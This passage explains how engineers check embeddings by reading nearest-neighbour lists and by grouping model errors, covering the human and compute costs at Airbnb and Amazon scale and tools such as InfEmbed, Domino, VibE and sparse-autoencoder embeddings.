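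Software can apply the same idea without anyone reading the lists. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) measures the overlap between the neighbour lists of image models and language models, then shuffles the pairing of captions and pictures 500 times to measure how much overlap arises by chance. For each pair of models, it reports the best match among all their layers and corrects for having chosen the best. People who choose which lists to show should take the same precaution, comparing the best of 100 real lists with the best of 100 control lists rather than with a typical control list.

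Listing neighbours under a second distance measure shows which ones depend on the choice of measure, provided the two measures can rank items differently. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity always produce the same list when all the vectors have length 1, so a ranking that corrects for hubs would be a better choice in that case. If two lists of ten share six neighbours, the second adds four items to inspect.

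Hiding which model produced each neighbour list prevents readers from favouring the one they built or expect to be better. This adds no reading if they were already going to compare two models, but somebody has to remove the names and shuffle the lists. Having a second reader judge the lists independently also shows how much the verdict depends on the reader.

For 30 lists of ten neighbours, the last three checks add up as follows:

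| Step | Neighbours to read |
|---|---|
| The original lists | 300 |
| One control list for each | 300 |
| New neighbours from a second measure, at four per list | 120 |
| A second reader for all of the above | 720 |
| Total | 1,440 |

At ten seconds per neighbour, the work grows from 50 minutes to four hours.

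## What inspection costs on a catalogue of millions

Checking 30 neighbour lists carefully can take half a day, and a large website may have millions of items whose lists could be checked. Airbnb, a company through which people rent out homes to travellers, is a good industrial case because its engineers have described several generations of embeddings. Their accounts cover an internal tool for viewing a home's nearest neighbours in the embedding and the numerical tests run before deployment.

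### An embedding of 4.5 million homes

In *Real-time Personalization using Embeddings for Search Ranking at Airbnb*, Grbovic and Cheng (2018) describe how the company gave each of 4.5 million homes a vector of 32 numbers. They adapted word2vec, treating the homes a guest clicked on in one session like the words of a sentence, so homes that guests often viewed in the same session ended up close together. The training data contained 800 million sessions, each ending after 30 minutes without a click. Airbnb retrained the embedding from scratch every day.

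Training used no photographs, so the engineers wanted to know whether the vectors still captured a home's architecture, style and feel, which are hard to record in a database. They built an internal tool that let staff look up any home and see its nearest neighbours. The neighbours often shared the home's style. A video of the tool included houseboats, treehouses and castles.

Anyone can check whether a castle's neighbours are castles, but most of the catalogue is homes like an ordinary two-bedroom flat, and it is much harder to say which ten homes should be closest to one of those. Grbovic and Cheng don't report how many neighbour lists staff read, or any fault they found with the tool.

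The engineers used programs to check whether the embeddings reflected information recorded in the database. One program sorted the homes in California into 100 clusters so that the engineers could see on a map whether nearby homes were in the same cluster. Others compared the average similarity of homes of the same type or price range with that of homes of different types or price ranges.

A new home has no clicks to learn a vector from, so Airbnb gave it the average vector of three existing homes of similar type and price within ten miles. This method covered more than 98 per cent of new homes. If a new home has strange neighbours, the choice of those three homes may be the cause.

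Numerical tests came before full deployment. In one, a program ranked homes by their similarity to the last one a guest had clicked, then checked how high the home the guest eventually booked ranked. In a talk on the work, Grbovic describes the offline testing as rigorous and says successful online tests followed. The online tests were A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users the new system and the rest the old one. Clicks on the "similar listings" panel rose by 21 per cent, and 4.9 per cent more guests used it to find the home they booked.

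### How Airbnb tested later embeddings

Bykau and Zou (2024), in *Learning and Applying Airbnb Listing Embeddings in Two-Sided Marketplace*, describe an embedding that helps hosts set prices by showing them the prices of similar homes. The network learned to pick out the home a guest had booked from the other homes in the same training batch. It could usually do this by location alone when the other homes came from all over the world, but location helped little when they came from the same region. The engineers tried both arrangements and a mixture, and used a program to score the neighbour lists each one produced.

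| Other homes in the batch | Booked home in top 50 | Neighbours' match in location | Neighbours' match in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same region | 81.80% | 11.22% | 43.07% |
| From anywhere | 92.84% | 61.38% | 39.17% |
| Mixture of both | 96.61% | 87.16% | 45.22% |

The location score revealed a serious fault in the first embedding without anyone reading a list of neighbours. A person would probably have noticed the fault within a few lists too, since most of the neighbours were in the wrong place.

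A good overall score can also hide a weakness. When the engineers next corrected a bias towards popular homes, the share of booked homes in the top 50 rose only from 96.61 to 96.68 per cent. In a harder test, which compared homes only with others in the same location, the share rose from 8.13 to 11.56 per cent.

*BiListing* (Guy, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent embedding, built from homes' photographs and descriptions, that also came with an internal tool. Staff can enter a home and see its nearest neighbours by text, by photographs or by both. The tool's stated purpose is to find homes with certain features, though staff could also use it for debugging. The researchers report that the neighbours were similar in location, property type and main amenities, but they print no examples for privacy reasons.

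Guy and colleagues compared the photograph-based vectors with an updated version of the 2018 embedding by having a program guess facts about each home from its nearest neighbours. The table shows how accurate some of the guesses were.

| Fact guessed from the neighbours | New embedding (photographs) | Older embedding (guests' behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Urban or rural | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Type of space | 0.62 | 0.46 |
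| Number of bathrooms | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Number of reviews | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Number of bookings | 0.26 | 0.56 |

The last two rows suggest that the older embedding grouped homes partly by popularity. Staff comparing photographs in the 2018 tool could easily have missed this, because two castles look alike regardless of how many guests have booked them.

Airbnb again measured the effect on search before deciding to deploy the new vectors. Adding them to the search system raised its offline ranking score by 0.425 per cent, above the 0.3 per cent that Airbnb typically needs for a detectable rise in bookings. An A/B test then found a statistically significant increase in guests who booked and didn't cancel.

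Abdool, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Embedding-Based Retrieval to Airbnb Search*, describe a system that uses vectors to choose which homes a slower, more accurate model should rank. To test it, they replayed real searches on separate machines, used the slower model to score every eligible home, and measured how many of the top-scoring homes the new system had retrieved. This measure predicted the A/B test result for all of the roughly ten versions they tried. None of the Airbnb accounts offers similar evidence that reading neighbour lists predicts anything about bookings.

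Several early versions gave poor results, and the engineers found the reason by analysing the training data. Most of the examples came from the last 30 per cent of guests' searches, when people had already narrowed their choice. This might have made the neighbour lists look odd, but inspecting them wouldn't have revealed the cause.

### The cost of computing neighbours

An exact search compares the query with every other item. For one home in the 2018 catalogue, that means 4.5 million comparisons of 32 numbers each, or 144 million multiplications. An ordinary laptop can do this in well under a second. Finding the neighbours of all 4.5 million homes takes about 650 trillion multiplications. A graphics processor that does ten trillion a second would need about a minute for the arithmetic, plus time to move data and pick out the smallest distances.

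A billion items with 768 numbers each are far more demanding. At four bytes a number, the vectors alone take up

$$10^9 \times 768 \times 4 \approx 3.07 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}$$

or about 3 terabytes. Computing every item's exact neighbours would keep the same graphics processor busy for about two and a half years. But someone who wants to read only 30 lists needs only 30 searches. Those take a few seconds of arithmetic, and a single pass through the stored vectors serves all 30, which takes about ten minutes if the disk can deliver five gigabytes a second.

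Compression can reduce the memory needed. Guy and colleagues shrank each home's vector from 1,024 numbers to 40 for use in search ranking, storing each number in one byte. A billion such vectors would fit in 40 gigabytes. They chose 40 numbers because using more improved ranking only slightly, but each home may not have kept the same neighbours.

Websites that must answer many searches quickly usually use approximate search, which skips most of the comparisons. Abdool and colleagues tested two kinds:

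- **An inverted file (IVF)** divides the items into clusters in advance. The program compares a query with the centre of each cluster, then searches only the closest few clusters. With 4.5 million items in 2,000 clusters of equal size, searching the ten closest takes about 24,500 comparisons, some 180 times fewer than an exact search. It misses any neighbour that lies in another cluster.
- **HNSW** links each item to some of its neighbours, forming a network with several layers. The program starts in the top layer, which has few items and long links, and keeps moving to whichever linked item is closer to the query. It then continues in the denser layers below. It can miss a neighbour that none of its routes reach.

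Airbnb chose IVF even though HNSW found more of the true neighbours on average. Hosts change prices and availability about 10,000 times a second, and nearly every search has a filter, such as an area of the map. HNSW used too much memory under these conditions, and Airbnb's implementation of it had trouble keeping up with the changes. With IVF, a home's cluster number could be used as one more filter.

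Searching more clusters gives more complete results but takes longer. Abdool and colleagues chose the number to search by comparing the IVF results with those of an exact search. They also found that grouping homes by dot product produced clusters of very unequal size, although dot product and Euclidean distance had done about equally well in offline tests. A search is slow whenever one of the closest clusters is huge.

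*NNCR*, by Kuo, Chu and colleagues at Amazon, gives timings for a larger catalogue, using a system that corrects product labels by looking at neighbours. They worked with 114 million products, each represented by a vector of 128 numbers. Building the index took half a minute, and an exact search then took 2.6 hours on average on machines with eight graphics processors. These timings are from 2023, so current hardware should be faster.

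Kuo and colleagues also tried locality-sensitive hashing, an approximate method that gives items short codes based on random directions and compares only items whose codes match. It took 1.3 hours, apparently on a cluster of 40 ordinary servers, but returned only 14 per cent of the 3.1 billion pairs that an exact search for 80 neighbours found. IVF came much closer to exact search, recovering only 1.7 percentage points fewer of the known product labels, but the engineers rejected it because the program sometimes crashed.

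Approximate search is risky for debugging because it can miss neighbours that might have explained why a list looked strange. Filters can also hide faults. Bykau and Zou sped up their search by considering only homes in the same area. If the embedding had placed a flat in Paris next to a hotel room in Lima, the hotel room would never appear on the flat's list. An engineer can avoid both problems by running an exact, unfiltered search for the few items whose neighbours a person will inspect.

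### The cost of reading them

Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to read a list of ten homes. That is two seconds per home, enough to notice a castle among flats but not to compare descriptions. At the ten seconds per neighbour assumed for more careful work, every figure in the table below would be five times as large.

| Collection | Memory for the vectors | Time to read every list |
|---|---|---|
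| Airbnb in 2018, 4.5 million homes | 0.6 GB | 25,000 hours |
| Amazon's experiment, 114 million products | 58 GB | 633,000 hours |
| A billion items with 768 numbers each | 3,070 GB | 5.6 million hours |

For Airbnb in 2018, reading the neighbours would have taken one person 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work, and the embedding changed every day. Faster processors reduce the time needed to compute the neighbours, but not the time a person needs to read them.

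Grouping products with almost identical vectors reduces the reading a little. Kuo and colleagues treated each such group as one item, which reduced the number of items to search by 35 per cent. A person could read one list per group, but for their products that would still take about 400,000 hours.

### Searching without a hypothesis

Nobody would read every list, so a more realistic question is how long it takes to come across a fault. If a share *p* of the items have it, the number of random lists needed for a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one is

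$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Share of items with the fault | Lists to read | Time at 20 seconds a list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 17 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 166 hours |

A fault in one of every 10,000 homes would affect 450 of Airbnb's 4.5 million. Finding one of those 450 by checking homes at random would take about a month of full-time work.

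A good score could reduce that month to ten minutes, because 29 lists are enough if one in ten of the top-ranked items has the fault. But the fault would then have to be a thousand times more common among the items read than in the whole catalogue, and few scores achieve that. Land and Bartolo's score for barely learned tokens picked out faulty ones about 45 times as often as a random draw would. A similar gain here would leave about 665 lists, or nearly four hours of reading. SelfClean only about doubled the rate at which wrong labels were found on ImageNet, and that gain would leave 83 hours. Both scores also work only for a kind of fault that somebody has already thought of.

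The estimate of 166 hours may be too high, because it counts only the item someone looked up. A list of ten neighbours shows 11 items, including the one looked up, and a misplaced item may be obvious on another item's list, as " SolidGoldMagikarp" was. If the faulty items appear on other lists as often as the average item does, and rarely share a list, about 2,700 lists would be enough, which would take 15 hours.

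The estimate may also be too low, because a reader can look at a faulty list and miss the fault. A reader who overlooks half the faulty lists needs to inspect twice as many lists, which takes 333 hours. If the reader wrongly suspects one ordinary list in 100, the 29,956 lists would produce about 300 false alarms and contain three real faults. Investigating each for ten minutes would take another 50 hours. If the score had raised the rate to one in ten, the 29 lists would contain about three real faults and probably produce no false alarms.

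### Is the method too costly?

Two of the nine people interviewed for Emblaze found neighbour lists too slow except for demonstrations. A full argument for that view on a large catalogue might run as follows:

1. There are too many lists to read.
2. Computing the neighbours of millions of items is expensive.
3. The lists go out of date whenever the embedding changes.
4. Only a person can judge whether a list makes sense.

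If all four claims are true, reading neighbour lists is a poor way to check a large embedding. There is an objection to each claim, though some objections are stronger than others.

However large the catalogue is, a random sample of 299 neighbour lists will probably include any fault that affects at least one item in 100. The Airbnb embedding that had neighbours in the wrong places would have failed this check almost immediately.

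Rare faults are a stronger reason to say the method takes too much work, and they can matter a great deal. Amazon uses its labels to keep illegal and unsafe products off sale, and mislabelling one product in 10,000 would affect 11,400 of the 114 million. An A/B test would probably miss a fault this rare. Even if 450 typical Airbnb homes lost all their bookings, total bookings would fall by only 0.01 per cent.

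Computing the neighbours is the weakest reason to call inspection costly. A person reading 300 lists needs only 300 searches. Bykau and Zou found that comparing every home with millions of others took too much computation, but they needed lists for the whole catalogue. Amazon's hardware completed exact searches for many millions of products in an afternoon. Setting up the software takes an engineer some time, but websites that already use embeddings for search have most of it in place.

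An old list of neighbours can stay accurate even though Airbnb's newer systems recompute the vectors every day, because they don't retrain the network each time. Bykau and Zou report that training takes 13 to 20 passes through the data, and that each pass took just under a day on 16 machines until they found a way to more than halve that time. Between trainings the network stays the same, so a home whose details haven't changed keeps the same vector. Its list changes only if other homes' vectors change, or if homes are added to or removed from the catalogue.

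A program can find the neighbour lists that have changed and show a person only the new neighbours. Bykau and Zou used a related idea to save computing time. They changed homes' features at random and found that amenities such as a pool, free parking or a jacuzzi moved the vectors most, so a change to one of these is a good reason to recompute a home's neighbours promptly.

After a full retraining, this saves less work, because many lists may change by chance. Reading a new sample of 299 lists takes an hour and 40 minutes. That would be a heavy burden with daily retraining, as in 2018, but a small one when training takes several days. It is also short compared with an A/B test, which typically runs for three weeks, according to Airbnb's *Personalizing Airbnb search by learning from the guest journey*.

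Software can also judge neighbour lists when the right answer is in a database, as Airbnb's programs did for location and capacity. But these programs can check only what someone has recorded and thought to compare. No field recorded a home's style, so Airbnb's staff looked at neighbours themselves in 2018. Language models can read lists too, including those that require some understanding of the items.

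The size of the catalogue is therefore a good reason not to read every neighbour list, and not to rely on random samples to find rare faults. It is not a good reason to avoid reading a few hundred lists, especially if a hypothesis or a score helped choose them.

### Amazon's labels, which software revises

Amazon's product classification system shows that neighbours can be useful even when hardly anyone reads them. The catalogue has billions of items, and the system can have more than 100,000 classes, which determine, for example, how Amazon may ship a product and which buyers it suits. Amazon also needed to identify face masks when demand was high, to prevent price gouging. Kuo and colleagues write that checking every uncertain label by hand "would be impossible at this scale".

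NNCR, short for "Nearest Neighbor approach for Classification Revision", works in four steps:

1. It turns each product's title into a vector by averaging the word2vec vectors of its words, giving more weight to distinctive ones.
2. It finds up to 30 nearest neighbours among products that people have already labelled, and discards any that are more than a distance of 1.0 away.
3. For each class, it looks at the neighbours that have a human decision. If all of them agree, it predicts the same answer for the product. If they disagree, it makes no prediction.
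4. It gives each prediction a confidence score, which rises with the number of agreeing neighbours and their closeness. If the score is high enough and the prediction differs from the product's current label, the program proposes a revision.

Suppose two of a product's neighbours are labelled as phones and a third as not a phone. The program then makes no prediction about whether the product is a phone. If the third neighbour is also labelled as not food, and the others haven't been labelled either way, the program predicts with low confidence that the product isn't food. This rule keeps a wrong human label from spreading when other neighbours contradict it, but not when it is the only label available.

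The rule also makes predictions more cautious as the list gets longer, because one distant neighbour can rule out a prediction that all the closer ones support. When Kuo and colleagues raised the number of neighbours from 15 to 150, precision (the share of predictions that were right) rose by 0.9 percentage points, but the share of known labels recovered fell by 5.6 points.

The researchers chose 1.0 as the maximum distance after studying the embedding. They give three pairs of products as examples. Two scooters of the same model, one green and one black, are 0.2 apart. Two boot liners for different cars are 0.5 apart, and a plush American football player and a plush baseball mascot are 1.0 apart. Here, looking at a few neighbours helps to justify a rule that a program then applies to millions of products.

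NNCR proposed 16 million revisions on a stream of new products. About a third were revisions that Amazon's existing combination of models had not proposed. Checking all 16 million at 20 seconds each would take a person about 89,000 hours.

It is less clear how many of the revisions were right. The new products had no human labels, so Kuo and colleagues counted all proposed revisions instead of only the correct ones. For labelled products, they report only how much better NNCR did than locality-sensitive hashing, not NNCR's actual precision.

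NNCR also treats a product's label as the likely mistake when it differs from the neighbours' labels, whereas a person debugging an embedding suspects the product's position. A badly placed product can therefore have its correct label replaced. Kuo and colleagues mention how hard it is to tell a face mask from a hoodie with a face cover. If the products' titles put such a hoodie among the masks, the masks could all share a label that is wrong for the hoodie.

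Checking a random sample of 300 of the 16 million proposals could measure this risk. At 20 seconds each, this would take an hour and 40 minutes and show the share of correct proposals to within about six percentage points. If the reviewer also saw the neighbours behind each wrong proposal, the same sample could suggest whether bad labels or badly placed products were causing most of the errors.

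## Letting software group the errors before a person reads them

A random sample of Amazon's proposed revisions could show how many were wrong, but somebody would still have to work out what the wrong ones had in common. Software can help by sorting a model's errors into groups of similar items, which gives a person somewhere to start reading. Researchers call such a group a slice if its members share a trait, such as being photographs of stop signs in snow, and the model does unusually badly on them. Emblaze suggests groups of items whose neighbours changed together between two embeddings, whereas the methods below mostly start from a record of one model's errors.

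### Guesses that engineers seldom test

Before designing *VibE*, researchers at Apple interviewed seven engineers who worked on face reconstruction, object detection and dividing images into labelled regions. All seven looked for causes by examining one or more bad results. They then formed a hypothesis, but seldom tested it before changing the model, the data or the way they measured performance.

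Testing was slow because the labels rarely recorded the suspected cause. One engineer found that a food detector did badly on burgers, but all the low-scoring burger photographs also showed other dishes. The fries might have been the problem, or the bread, or neither. Finding out required photographs of burgers with fries but no bread, and of burgers with bread but no fries, but no label listed the side dishes. Another engineer reported spending one to two hours picking out images by hand. Skipping the test can waste another team's work, because the remedy is often to ask them to collect or label more data.

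### From groups to suggested causes

The tool that came out of these interviews works in four steps:

1. **Group.** CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, turns each image into a vector. A clustering method such as k-means then divides the images into groups, which the engineer can rank by the model's average score.
2. **Summarise.** One model writes a caption for every image, and the language model GPT-4o describes what a group's captions have in common.
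3. **Suggest.** GPT-4o compares the captions of the group's ten worst results with those of its ten best, and lists ten concepts that fit the worst results better.
4. **Search.** The engineer types a description, and CLIP finds matching images in the whole collection. The tool then compares the model's scores on these images with its scores elsewhere.

The program ranks the ten suggested concepts by how well each separates the bad results from the good. A concept's score estimates the chance that a random bad image is closer to it, by CLIP similarity, than a random good image is. A useless concept should score 0.5 on average, but with only ten images on each side, the best of ten useless concepts would typically score about 0.7. A high rank is therefore weak evidence for a concept, and the suggestions are hypotheses to test by searching.

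### What six engineers found

Six engineers tried the tool for 15 to 20 minutes each, two on each of three tasks. The clearest finding came from an object detector. One engineer divided 4,905 photographs into 50 groups, and the group with the worst score showed fruit in markets and streets. Its reference labels were visibly inconsistent, outlining each banana separately in some photographs and the whole bunch in others. A search for "fruit in market", one of the suggested concepts, retrieved 77 of the group's 109 images. Those 77 accounted for most of the low scores, and the detector did about as well on the other 32 as on the whole collection.

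The second task used a model that takes one picture of an object and generates views from other angles. An engineer opened a group of containers with high errors, followed a suggestion about "objects with holes or cutouts", and narrowed the search to plant containers with holes. Seven of the 22 objects found by the search were in the group. Without those seven, the group's average error was no longer significantly above normal, and the engineer concluded that the holes explained the errors. This is weak evidence, because the search had found the group's worst results, and removing the worst results from any group lowers its average error. Filling in the holes and running the model again would be a better test.

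The other engineer on this task, who knew the model well, found a different cause by looking at individual results. A toy car had a bunny on top, but the model had been given a picture of the underside, where the bunny didn't show. The tool's groups could hardly have revealed this, because the tool represented each object by the average of its vectors from 56 angles, which removes most of the information about which angle the model was given.

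In the third task, a network compressed photographs of faces and rebuilt them. The worst of 50 groups had a summary about headscarves and glasses, but most of its pictures showed the same woman giving speeches, so the group alone was mostly evidence about one person. The engineer then searched the whole collection for headscarves and hats, and separately for glasses, and found unusually high errors in both searches. In one example, the network had turned a red hat into red hair.

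Five of the six engineers formed hypotheses from the generated summaries. The sixth found the summaries helpful but preferred to look at the images. Some summaries, such as "people in various clothing", were too vague to use. Text search also had problems. A search for "makeup" returned mostly women, and CLIP handled negation and numbers badly, so an engineer couldn't reliably find people "not wearing hat" or pictures of "two bananas". The trial had no comparison group and didn't measure how much time the tool saved.

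### Grouping errors by their cause

CLIP groups images by what they show, but a model can get two pictures of the same thing wrong for different reasons. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) argue that the errors in a slice should be "wrong for the same reason". They look for that reason in the training data, using a method called InfEmbed.

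The method relies on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example *z* would rise if engineers removed a training example *z′* and retrained the model:

$$I(z',z)=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇*L*(*z*) measures how the loss on *z* changes with a small change in each of the model's weights. The Hessian, *H*, describes how the loss curves around the trained weights, which helps determine how far the weights would move if *z′* were removed from the training data. The influence is positive if training on *z′* lowers the loss on *z*, and negative if it raises it.

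Wang and colleagues treat the complete list of influences on a test example, one for every training example, as the cause of the model's prediction. With a million training examples, each list would have a million numbers, so the method compresses them:

1. It approximates *H*⁻¹ by a product *M*λ⁻¹*M*ᵀ that keeps only the most important directions, 100 in most of the experiments.
2. It gives each example a vector of 100 numbers, μ(*z*) = λ^(−1/2)*M*ᵀ∇*L*(*z*). The approximate influence of *z′* on *z* is then simply the dot product μ(*z′*)·μ(*z*).
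3. It divides the test examples into groups by running k-means on these vectors.
4. For each group with low accuracy, it adds up the members' vectors and finds the training examples whose dot product with the sum is most negative. These are the group's "opponents", the examples that appear to do it the most harm.

Test examples with nearby vectors must have similar lists of influences. For any training example *z′*, the difference between its influences on *z*₁ and *z*₂ is μ(*z′*)·(μ(*z*₁) − μ(*z*₂)), which can't exceed the length of μ(*z′*) times the distance between the two vectors.

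A simplified version shows how this differs from grouping by appearance. If the method uses only the network's last layer and ignores *H*, the similarity of two examples is

$$\bigl[(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\bigr]\times\bigl[x\cdot x'\bigr]$$

where *x* is the example's vector in the last layer, *p* lists the predicted probabilities, and *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network that knows only wolves and huskies is 90 per cent sure that a certain wolf is a husky. The table compares that photograph with three others that look just like it, so that *x·x′* is 1 each time.

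| Photograph | Network's answer | Similarity to the misclassified wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Another wolf | Husky, 90% sure | 1.62 |
| Another wolf | Wolf, 95% sure | 0.09 |
| A husky | Wolf, 90% sure | −1.62 |

Grouping by appearance would put all four photographs together. InfEmbed would tend to group the misclassified wolf with only the first of the other three. It can do this because it uses the correct labels, which an ordinary neighbour search doesn't need.

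### Snakes and clocks

Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on dcbench, a collection of 1,235 models with planted faults. Some models were trained on too few examples of one kind, some learned a misleading shortcut, and some were trained on wrong labels. The table gives the share of the top ten items in a reported group that belonged to the planted group. Each cell lists the result for Domino first, then InfEmbed. Domino, the best earlier method on this benchmark, groups images by their CLIP vectors, labels and predictions.

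| Data | Too few examples | Shortcut | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Medical images | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| Medical time series | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine cases, but about a third of the items at the top of its groups still didn't belong. On another benchmark, SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91 per cent of the planted faults, compared with 85 per cent for PlaneSpot, the best earlier method. However, InfEmbed's false discovery rate was about twice as high as PlaneSpot's, 15 per cent compared with 7 per cent.

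Wang and colleagues ran InfEmbed on a real classifier and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, looking for groups of at least 25 images on which the model was right no more than 40 per cent of the time. It found 25 groups, with 954 images in total. The reported accuracies imply that these groups contained about 40 per cent of the model's errors in 19 per cent of the images. Looking at four members and four opponents of each group would mean viewing 200 images, which takes a little over half an hour at ten seconds each.

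One group combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. The four strongest opponents were training images of a gong and of instruments such as a barometer and an odometer. Wang and colleagues noticed that all four had something like a clock hand, and concluded that the network confused the hand's thin shape with a snake. People would be unlikely to find this by reading neighbour lists based on appearance, because few would think to look up snakes and clocks together. Wang and colleagues don't report removing the opponents and retraining, so their explanation remains a guess.

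They got firmer evidence from an experiment with bone X-rays. They added an artificial mark to every training image from one age group and left the test images unmarked. For each of three kinds of mark, InfEmbed found a cluster of errors from that age group, and about 80 per cent of the cluster's opponents were marked training images.

A test on news articles suggests that a simpler method would sometimes be enough. The model sorted 7,600 articles into four topics and made 475 errors, about 92 per cent of which fell into nine of InfEmbed's groups. But four topics can be confused in only 12 ways, and one of the two groups that Wang and colleagues print consists entirely of business articles that the model classified as world news. An ordinary table of correct and predicted topics would have grouped those articles too. Reading the two groups still helped explain the errors, because it suggested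 that country names had caused the mistakes in one and that many of the labels were wrong in the other.

### How often people describe a group correctly

Benchmarks check whether a program finds the planted group, but an engineer also has to work out what the group has in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this for a network that recognised objects in photographs. For each of five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli, they took four groups of images from each of Domino, PlaneSpot, and a baseline that drew misclassified images at random.

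Each student saw 12 groups without knowing where they came from. For each group, the student looked at 20 images, described where the model did badly, and marked the images that fitted the description. Three students saw each of the 60 groups, which produced 180 descriptions.

The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy for that kind of object. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

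| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Both programs did significantly better than random errors on the number of images that fitted, but only Domino did so on correct descriptions. The researchers used CLIP to find candidate photographs before checking them by eye, which may have favoured Domino because it groups images by CLIP vectors. PlaneSpot had found 85 per cent of the planted faults on SpotCheck and Domino 64 per cent, so a better benchmark score doesn't guarantee that people will understand the groups better.

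A consistent group was no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the student's description, 60 per cent of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61 per cent for Domino and PlaneSpot overall. This is probably because the programs select errors. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 100 photographs of giraffes near trees, the same rate as for giraffes in general. A program that collects those 20 failures produces a perfectly consistent group, and a reader will conclude that trees are the problem because the 80 successes that would refute this are not shown.

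People also disagreed about how to describe the groups. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30 per cent, they gave three different descriptions.

Participants in the study took 30 to 55 minutes for 12 groups, or about three and a half minutes per group. Checking 40 photographs at ten seconds each would add nearly seven minutes per group, so most of the time would go on checking. By this rough estimate, if groups from every source took equally long, one correct description would take about 14 minutes with Domino, roughly half the 29 minutes needed with random errors.

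### Starting from a hypothesis instead of a group

Some errors depend on how objects relate to each other, and one vector per image may not capture that. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, therefore reverses the order and starts with conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground". A language model proposes some of these conditions, and others come from captions of the images. A model that takes both images and text then scores how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1, and the program keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the score rises.

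This builds in a test that the engineers interviewed for *VibE* usually skipped, but the test is lenient. The program examines many short stretches of the scores and keeps the steepest rise it finds, so some conditions could pass by chance. The test also can't distinguish a cause from something that tends to accompany it.

To evaluate the method, three experts defined 42 kinds of error in more than 12,000 images, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching individual errors to those kinds. For object detection, 73 per cent of the top ten items for a condition were correct, compared with 63 per cent for the best alternative. The researchers had removed all errors outside the 42 kinds, so the method may do worse on real data, where many errors fit no pattern.

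### Embeddings with readable coordinates

A sparse autoencoder can give text embeddings coordinates that people understand. It is a small network that takes a vector *x* from inside a language model and converts it into a much longer list *a*, from which it can approximately rebuild the original:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ is a simple function applied to each number. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to bring *x̂* close to *x* while keeping nearly all the numbers in *a* at zero. As a result, each position in *a*, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs.

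Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turned this into a toolkit for examining large collections of text. They ran each text through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value that each of 65,536 features reached on any token. These values are the coordinates of the text's embedding. A language model named most of the features by comparing ten phrases that activate each one with ten that don't.

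These embeddings can capture how a text is written as well as what it is about. When Jiang and colleagues searched for cases of a model stuck in a repetitive loop, an ordinary embedding returned a text that discussed loops, while the new one returned a text that repeated itself. They also grouped 1,000 answers to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the answers by subject, such as time or money. The new embeddings, limited to features related to reasoning, grouped them by style, for example putting together answers that used words like "First" and "Then".

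In a case that closely resembles debugging, researchers studied 10,000 examples used to train the language model Tulu 3. Features for mathematics in the questions often occurred with a feature for "hope" in the answers. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers ended with "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new questions to test Tulu 3 and found that it had learned to use the phrase for problems with several parts and a named character, including some programming questions. A language model given the same data had not reported the pattern.

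The groups were less reliable on other material. A language model tested the groups' descriptions by using them alone to assign texts to groups. One group from the Pile, a mixed collection of texts, was described as "Abbreviated or Incomplete User Input", and the model assigned none of the group's texts to that description. Neither the new embeddings nor the ordinary ones recovered the known emotions in a set of tweets. If an autoencoder has many features for sadness and few for surprise, it may divide sad texts into several groups instead of separating them from texts that express surprise.

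The toolkit also can't report a feature it lacks. Jiang and colleagues found names for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and suggest the company that made the autoencoder had removed many harmful ones. An engineer looking for harmful content might therefore miss the faults that matter most.

### What the readable features cost

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with two others in which a language model reads pairs of answers and lists the differences. One method then summarises the differences, and the other clusters them. The table shows how many tokens each method processed, in millions.

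| Comparison | Readable features | Language model, summaries | Language model, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models with one another | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A fine-tuned model with its original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One model with and without an added instruction | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The program saves the most compute when the same texts appear in many comparisons, because it calculates their features only once. Ordinary embeddings take less compute than either approach, but they don't describe how the texts differ.

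The features used fewer tokens, but their answers weren't always as good. In a test with known differences, a language model scored 0.90 out of 1 at identifying film genres, while the features scored 0.75. On differences of tone, the language model scored 0.78 and the features 0.80.

### Language models as readers

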